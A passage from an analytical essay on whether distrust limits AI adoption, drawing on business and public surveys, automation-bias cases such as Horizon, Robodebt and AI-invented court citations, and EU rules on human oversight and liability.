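| Data protection | 52.7% | 8.0% |
| AI not useful | 17.8% | 2.1% |

In each row, the second column is between 12% and 15% of the first, so the two columns are consistent if roughly one medium-sized firm in seven had considered AI without using it. This conversion is approximate because the first column covers all firms with ten or more staff. Missing expertise is the main obstacle for firms that have considered AI, but the seven in ten of those firms that report it make up only about one in ten of all firms.

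Most firms outside the 2.1% either use AI already or have never considered it, and a firm that has never considered AI may well think it useless. The figure therefore can't support Markeviciute's conclusion that most European companies understand AI might be useful to them.

The ECB survey is more helpful on trust because it offered distrust as an answer. Firms that did not use AI, or used it less than significantly, gave these reasons:

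| Reason | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 25% |
| Data, privacy and ethical concerns | 19% |
| Incompatible software or hardware | 19% |
| AI not useful | 16% |
| Distrust of AI's results | 13% |
| Costs exceed benefits | 9% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to count one main reason per firm. If so, removing distrust alone could turn at most 13% of these firms into significant users, raising significant use from 7% of all firms to about 19%. Providing the missing skills could raise it to about 30%. Both are high estimates, since a firm that overcame its main obstacle would often face another.

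Distrust is an obstacle for a minority of euro-area firms. It was more common in a group of countries with middling adoption, including France and Spain, where 16% of firms named it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that firms there have enough experience of AI to see its potential but remain cautious about its output. If so, some of the distrust may be justified. The survey did not test the software, so its results don't distinguish managers who distrust software that gets too many invoices wrong from managers who underrate good software.

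### What "not applicable" can hide

When a firm says it has no use for AI, it may be right. A roofing company needs people to work on roofs, which AI can't yet do. But the person answering may also not know what AI can do, or may have looked at it briefly and not been convinced.

DSIT's follow-up interviews with 100 businesses include examples of the first kind. A mid-sized retailer struggled to picture a real use for AI in a shop. At a large retail business, the person who knew most about AI said "we're just not aware of all the solutions that are available to us". Someone in that position can only guess which obstacles the firm would face if it tried to use AI.

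The speed of British adoption also suggests that these answers can change. In early 2025, 16% of businesses used AI and another 5% planned to. If all of those plans had been carried out, adoption would have reached 21%, but a year later it was 32%. Leaving aside new businesses and sampling error, this means about a third of the adopters in 2026 had no plans to use AI in 2025. Most firms without plans had said they could see no use for AI. Some may since have found one, and others may have noticed AI features in software they already had.

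In the same interviews, most businesses had some concerns about AI, chiefly about data security and accuracy, but said these did not prevent or delay their use of it. This suggests that distrust is not the main limit on adoption, although the evidence is stronger for firms that already used AI, since their concerns had evidently not stopped them. Firms that did not use AI expressed more distrust, often because they had a limited understanding of how it would work in their business. In those firms, distrust and lack of understanding may be the same obstacle, which a demonstration on the firm's own work would address.

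Firms that try AI and then stop would know more about the real obstacles to using it, but surveys rarely identify them separately. In one British sample from 2023, 8.6% of firms used AI and 9.2% had tested or were still testing it but had not put it into use. For specialised software, the figures were 70% and 4.4%. Some of the firms in the 9.2% had probably just started testing. If many had finished and decided against AI, their reasons would help show whether the tools had failed or managers had been too cautious.

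### Better-managed firms adopt sooner

That sample comes from *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether management affects adoption. It used an official survey that scores firms on practices such as tracking performance, setting targets, training staff and preventing problems from recurring. Firms with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to be using AI in 2023, even after the researchers controlled for size, industry, age, region, productivity and foreign ownership. Adoption was roughly 10 percentage points higher in the best-managed tenth of firms than in the worst-managed tenth.

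Because the researchers measured management three years before adoption, AI can't have caused the higher scores. Coyle and colleagues also tested whether good firms are simply more likely to buy any technology, by repeating the analysis for other technologies. Management scores did not predict the use of robotics, specialised equipment or specialised software, and they predicted cloud computing less strongly than AI. Monitoring practices, such as tracking key figures and targets, mattered most. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were also more likely to use AI.

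The difference is real but small. AI users averaged 0.61 on the management score and non-users 0.59, while scores typically varied by about 0.16 from firm to firm. The main analysis also left out the 50% of firms that said AI did not apply to them, and better management might not help those firms find a use for it. Chatbots have also become easier to use since 2023, which may have made management matter less for simple tasks.

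These findings favour the view that slow organisations hold AI back, but they don't rule out trust as a factor. A firm that tracks its error rates and delivery times can find out whether an AI tool has improved them. Its managers may adopt AI sooner partly because they have better grounds for trusting the tools that work.

In a randomised experiment in the ECB survey, about 80% of firms underestimated the share of their competitors that had invested in AI, on average by 18 percentage points. When researchers told firms how much their domestic competitors had invested, the firms raised their own planned AI investment rates by nearly 2 percentage points. The firms learned nothing directly about how well AI works. They may have trusted AI more because they took their rivals' spending as a sign that it was worth buying, or they may have feared falling behind.

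### Use rises while opinion worsens

In Britain, AI use has risen while confidence in AI has fallen, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust were the main limit on adoption. While adoption among firms with ten or more staff rose from 12% to 35%, the share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a smaller shift against AI, with the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits rising from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

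These polls measure views of AI's benefits and risks, which are not quite the same as trust, and the public doesn't decide what firms buy. Public opinion might also have slowed adoption, with other factors more than offsetting the effect. But the figures show that adoption can nearly triple without public opinion improving.

Many people also use AI despite their worries. Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) reports that in a December 2025 poll, 69% of adults used AI tools and 75% were concerned about irresponsible uses of AI. Verian recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes the figures more reliable than those from an opt-in panel. In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week and that concerns about privacy and trust did not appear to stop regular use.

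The same pattern appears at work, though the evidence is thinner. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a survey of 130 public-sector staff in Scotland. AI tools were in everyday use, but average trust was 4.5 out of 10. Many respondents thought the rules were unclear and doubted that senior leaders had worked out what AI was for. The sample is too small to represent Scotland's public services, but it shows that high use and low trust can coexist in a workplace. Staff may be using AI only for tasks where they can easily catch its mistakes.

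When people are compared at one point in time, however, those who use AI more also trust it more. In YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms?*, 59% of people who used AI more than six times a week trusted its output somewhat or completely, compared with 24% of those who used it less than once a week. YouGov suggests that familiarity builds trust. It is just as possible that trust leads people to use AI, or that people whose work suits AI both use it more and see it succeed more often. Distrust would limit use only if trust leads people to use AI.

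The consultancy EY found that the most frequent users of AI were also the most concerned, according to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*. This is compatible with YouGov's finding, because YouGov asked whether people trusted the answers, while EY also asked about how companies and government handle data. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may find its answers reliable and still worry about how much of their personal data it collects.

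### Polls that offer trust as an answer

Distrust ranks higher when a poll of the public lists it as an obstacle. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 38% of respondents named a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier, more than any other barrier. This is the clearest survey evidence that distrust limits individual use. Even so, most respondents did not name it, and those who did may have been explaining why they use AI less, not why they avoid it entirely.

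The King's College poll of 2,055 adults found that 42% deliberately limit how much they use AI, including some who view it positively. They were largely worried about privacy and security, so more accurate answers would not change their behaviour much. A firm would have to address those worries separately, for example by keeping the data on its own computers.

The ECB's 13% and the Institute's 38% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the public is three times as distrustful as firms. The ECB figures appear to count only each firm's main reason, while people in the British poll seem to have been free to name several. Firms also have to consider skills and software, which someone using a chatbot on their phone doesn't.

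Organisations that commission polls often recommend what they sell or campaign for. EY, which advises companies on AI, responded to low public trust by recommending strong data foundations, clear accountability and visible human oversight. The British Chambers of Commerce, which represents businesses, wants more government support to help smaller firms overcome financial, technical and workforce barriers, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). When the ONS published its adoption figures, an executive at Nexthink, which sells software for monitoring how staff use technology, blamed shallow adoption on culture and visibility.

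The recommendations may still be right, and the organisations may have collected their data properly, but whoever writes the list of answers decides which obstacles can rank first. SMEweb's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports cost, skills and trust as the obstacles for 1,320 small British firms. DSIT's survey also covered many small firms, but trust could not appear among their obstacles because it was not on the list of answers. It would help if official statisticians, who have no product to sell, added distrust to their lists and asked separately whether the firm had found the AI unreliable in a trial.

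### Asking AI and letting it act

People are much more reluctant to let AI act than to ask it for help. In a YouGov survey from December 2025, 34% of British adults said they used AI frequently, but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Some 72% would not trust it to act on their behalf without approval. In EY's poll, 14% of respondents were comfortable with fully autonomous AI. Similarly, people in the experiments accepted a model's forecasts once they could adjust them.

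Comfort also depends on the task. ONS (2025) asked adults in Great Britain about AI in public transport. About half were comfortable with using it to identify fraud, but only 15% were comfortable with using it in air traffic management or self-driving vehicles. People may sensibly be more cautious where errors do more harm, since a collision is worse than a false fraud alert. They may also be judging systems they have never used, as most Americans did when they told pollsters they were afraid of driverless cars.

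These answers are the best survey evidence that distrust could limit how much people delegate to AI, even though it has not stopped them from consulting it. However, the answers are about imagined situations. Some people who now reject the idea of an autonomous service might accept one that saved them money, because in EY (2026) people were most comfortable with AI where it offered practical benefits such as faster responses and better value for money.

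How much the public's reluctance matters depends on who chooses to use the AI. If a bank offers an app that moves customers' savings without asking, customers can refuse it, and their distrust limits adoption directly. But they can't refuse when the bank uses software to decide their loan applications. Public distrust can slow this use only if customers leave for another bank, or if courts or lawmakers intervene.

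## Failures blamed on over-trust, and the law on human review

Courts and lawmakers usually intervene after an automated system has done harm. People often blame these failures on too much trust in the machine. That is sometimes right, but in other cases the people closest to the decision distrusted the machine and had no practical way to overrule it.

### A minute to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the shootings as examples of automation bias, because the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

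The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado gives more weight to the crew's circumstances. Patriot had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked the communications equipment to link them to other units, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

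Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors as automation bias when people had no reasonable chance to check. Their example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify them, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. By that standard, the Tornado shooting is also a doubtful example. The crew may well have trusted Patriot too much, but a more sceptical crew would have had little to check it against.

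### Horizon and Robodebt

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software had caused false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems properly.

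Many subpostmasters did not trust Horizon. They rang a helpline to report that the figures were wrong, but the software had no function for disputing a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded that they repay it. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The public inquiry concluded in 2025 that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. So misplaced trust only partly explains even the Post Office's actions.

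Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, identified supposed welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. Unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, they would receive a demand for money they did not owe.

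Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers. Robodebt removed most of that work and left the recipient to find the error. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" and found that a government department had received legal advice in 2014 that the scheme would need a change in the law. Better-calibrated trust among front-line staff would not have solved this, because the problem was in the rule the government had chosen to apply.

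Neither system was AI in the modern sense, but both are relevant because an organisation can make any system's output hard to challenge, however simple the software.

### Citations that AI made up

Individual automation bias is much easier to see in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, an increase of about five a day.

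Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American cases on the list. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The number of lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

Lawyers can look up whether a case exists, and *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that does this against more than 18 million citations. Lawyers who file an invented case have therefore usually failed to consult easily available evidence, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. Lawyers still need to check when they use products designed for them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time.

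Some people may rely on AI without meaning to. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a non-existent case. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison, points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and says it is no wonder that they depend on free or cheap AI tools. People without a lawyer can look up a citation, as lawyers can, but may not know that a chatbot can invent one. Without AI, they would often have to write the filing with no help, and we cannot tell from the list whether that would have gone better.

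### What case reports leave out

A good case report shows that a failure can happen and how it happened. The Tornado inquiry found contributing causes, such as missing communications equipment, that a laboratory experiment would probably have left out. But case reports don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the occasions when people followed correct advice.

The long list of invented citations has the same limitation. Nobody knows how many filings American lawyers used AI in, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The 361 cases would be about one in 2,800 if lawyers had used AI in a million filings in 2026, but one in 28 if they had used it in 10,000. The rapid rise could come from wider use of AI, from judges and opponents checking more carefully, or both.

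The list also consists mainly of errors that are easy to prove. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Accepting such a draft may harm the client more than one invented citation would, but a court is unlikely to notice these errors.

These cases also don't show that people alone would have done better. Gun crews have shot down friendly aircraft without computers, and lawyers misquoted cases long before ChatGPT. Robodebt comes closest to a useful comparison, because officials had earlier checked the same kind of discrepancy by hand. But they handled far fewer cases and sometimes used averaging themselves.

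### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems for hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

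For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to review each decision. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so monitoring many decisions at once might be enough. The strictest rule concerns software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule limits how much can be delegated to the software, whereas the general oversight duty mostly adds work.

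These rules do not apply yet. The EU revised the Act in July 2026. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

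A bank that installs credit-scoring software in 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for as long as it leaves the design largely alone. That gives it a reason to adopt early and then put off major improvements. In the short term, the law could speed up adoption while leaving the adopted systems worse than they need to be.

### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest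 the outcome.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), an EU Court of Justice case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

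Under the ruling, if officers almost always follow the score, a court may conclude that the score determined the outcome, whatever the bank's procedures say. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that even if a bank met its oversight duties under the AI Act and its officers were fully aware of automation bias, it could still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. But frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that decisions are automated, since careful officers would also usually agree with an accurate score.

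The limit may change, because the European Commission has proposed revising Article 22. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would abandon the current structure, a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

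### Why a duty to prevent bias is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the AI Act's rule on automation bias will be easy to enforce. They point out that the law places the duty on the supplier, who designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls the staff's workload, training and accountability, which also affect how much they over-rely on the system. A supplier might think a printed warning is enough, although in Skitka's experiment, telling people to verify an aid's instructions did not reduce their errors.

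A lack of awareness is also hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator would probably have to infer its absence from biased decisions. One bad decision rarely shows bias, since a careful person can also make a mistake. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be expensive, and there is no standard test for automation bias.

There is also often no agreed right answer. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a supplier promises that its hiring software will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the supplier's test, but the employer may reasonably consider it fair. If the overseer lets the result stand, a court cannot easily tell whether they judged it independently or deferred to the software.

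Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could check records for signs such as approvals made within seconds. They want technical standards to refer to the current state of research, and they want both the system's supplier and its user to be responsible.

The problem of proof is smaller if organisations collect evidence before anything goes wrong. A bank could insert applications with known errors into its officers' ordinary work, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its coding tool. The results would show whether the bank's review generally caught mistakes, though they would not prove that bias caused a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing each arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require everywhere.

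Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names; it does not mention algorithm aversion. A supplier worried about fines could therefore encourage overseers to doubt the software more than they should. The organisation and the people it makes decisions about would lose out when those overseers rejected good advice.

### Who pays for a mistake

In most professions, a person who follows bad AI advice is judged by the ordinary standard of whether a competent colleague would have done the same. A machine's recommendation is not a defence in itself. American courts have been especially clear that lawyers are responsible for whatever they sign. Vaquill reports that in one 2026 appeal, where the lawyer had used a well-known legal research product, the court said the risk remained "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Among the American lawyers'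 cases with a monetary penalty or fee award, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly.

When no professional reviews an AI's output before it reaches the customer, the firm is the obvious party to hold liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The supplier may also be liable under a revised EU directive that treats software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but it covers harms such as injury and property damage, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank.

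People can also be blamed for rejecting correct advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults act as jurors in a case where a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI, so a doctor whose AI recommended standard care was safest accepting it.

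In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist's missed diagnosis. About 73% sided with the patient when the radiologist had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

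Participants in both studies answered alone after reading a short description, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate. But if real juries react similarly, a radiologist has a reason to act on a flag that is probably false. An auditor would record this as over-reliance, even if the radiologist's trust in the AI were perfectly calibrated.

Insurers can spread these costs, but some have become wary. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it then had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One concern is that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, a risk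 that is much harder to spread than the separate mistakes of individual doctors.

Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. In 2025 the company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI model performs worse than in an initial assessment. To price such a policy, an insurer needs the same evidence of the error rate as a cautious manager. An exclusion raises the cost of delegation even for a firm that trusts its software, because the firm must bear the extra liability (k in the model) itself.

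### Safeguard or formality?

Supporters of mandatory review can point to Horizon and Robodebt, where people with good reason to dispute a result could not get anyone to examine it properly. A reviewer with the original evidence and the authority to cancel a debt could have stopped many of the false claims. Jovchevski and colleagues add the argument that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement, and that someone who defers to a machine against the evidence fails in that duty even if the machine is right.

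Critics reply that requiring human review by law does not make reviewers capable of it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight such policies expect, so the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. Experiments in which reviewers lowered accuracy support this criticism. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show beforehand that the proposed oversight works.

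The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer with two minutes per file may be in this position, since the bank can say that a person approved every decision and the supplier can say that its instructions warned about automation bias.

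Both sides are partly right, because "human review" can mean an officer with time, independent evidence and the authority to disagree, or one who clicks through a queue of cases. A law that requires only that a person be involved gives firms a reason to choose the cheaper kind of review. Regulators could instead ask firms for the share of planted errors their reviewers catch and the share of correct decisions they overturn. A firm whose reviewers did more harm than good would have to improve the review or replace it with another safeguard.

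One alternative is to have a person review a decision only when someone affected asks. This costs less than checking every file, and the person affected often has information the software lacks, such as which months they worked. Robodebt's victims could also object, but many paid debts they did not owe because they could not find old payslips or assumed the government was right. An appeal protects such people only if the organisation has to prove its claim and someone examines the evidence afresh.
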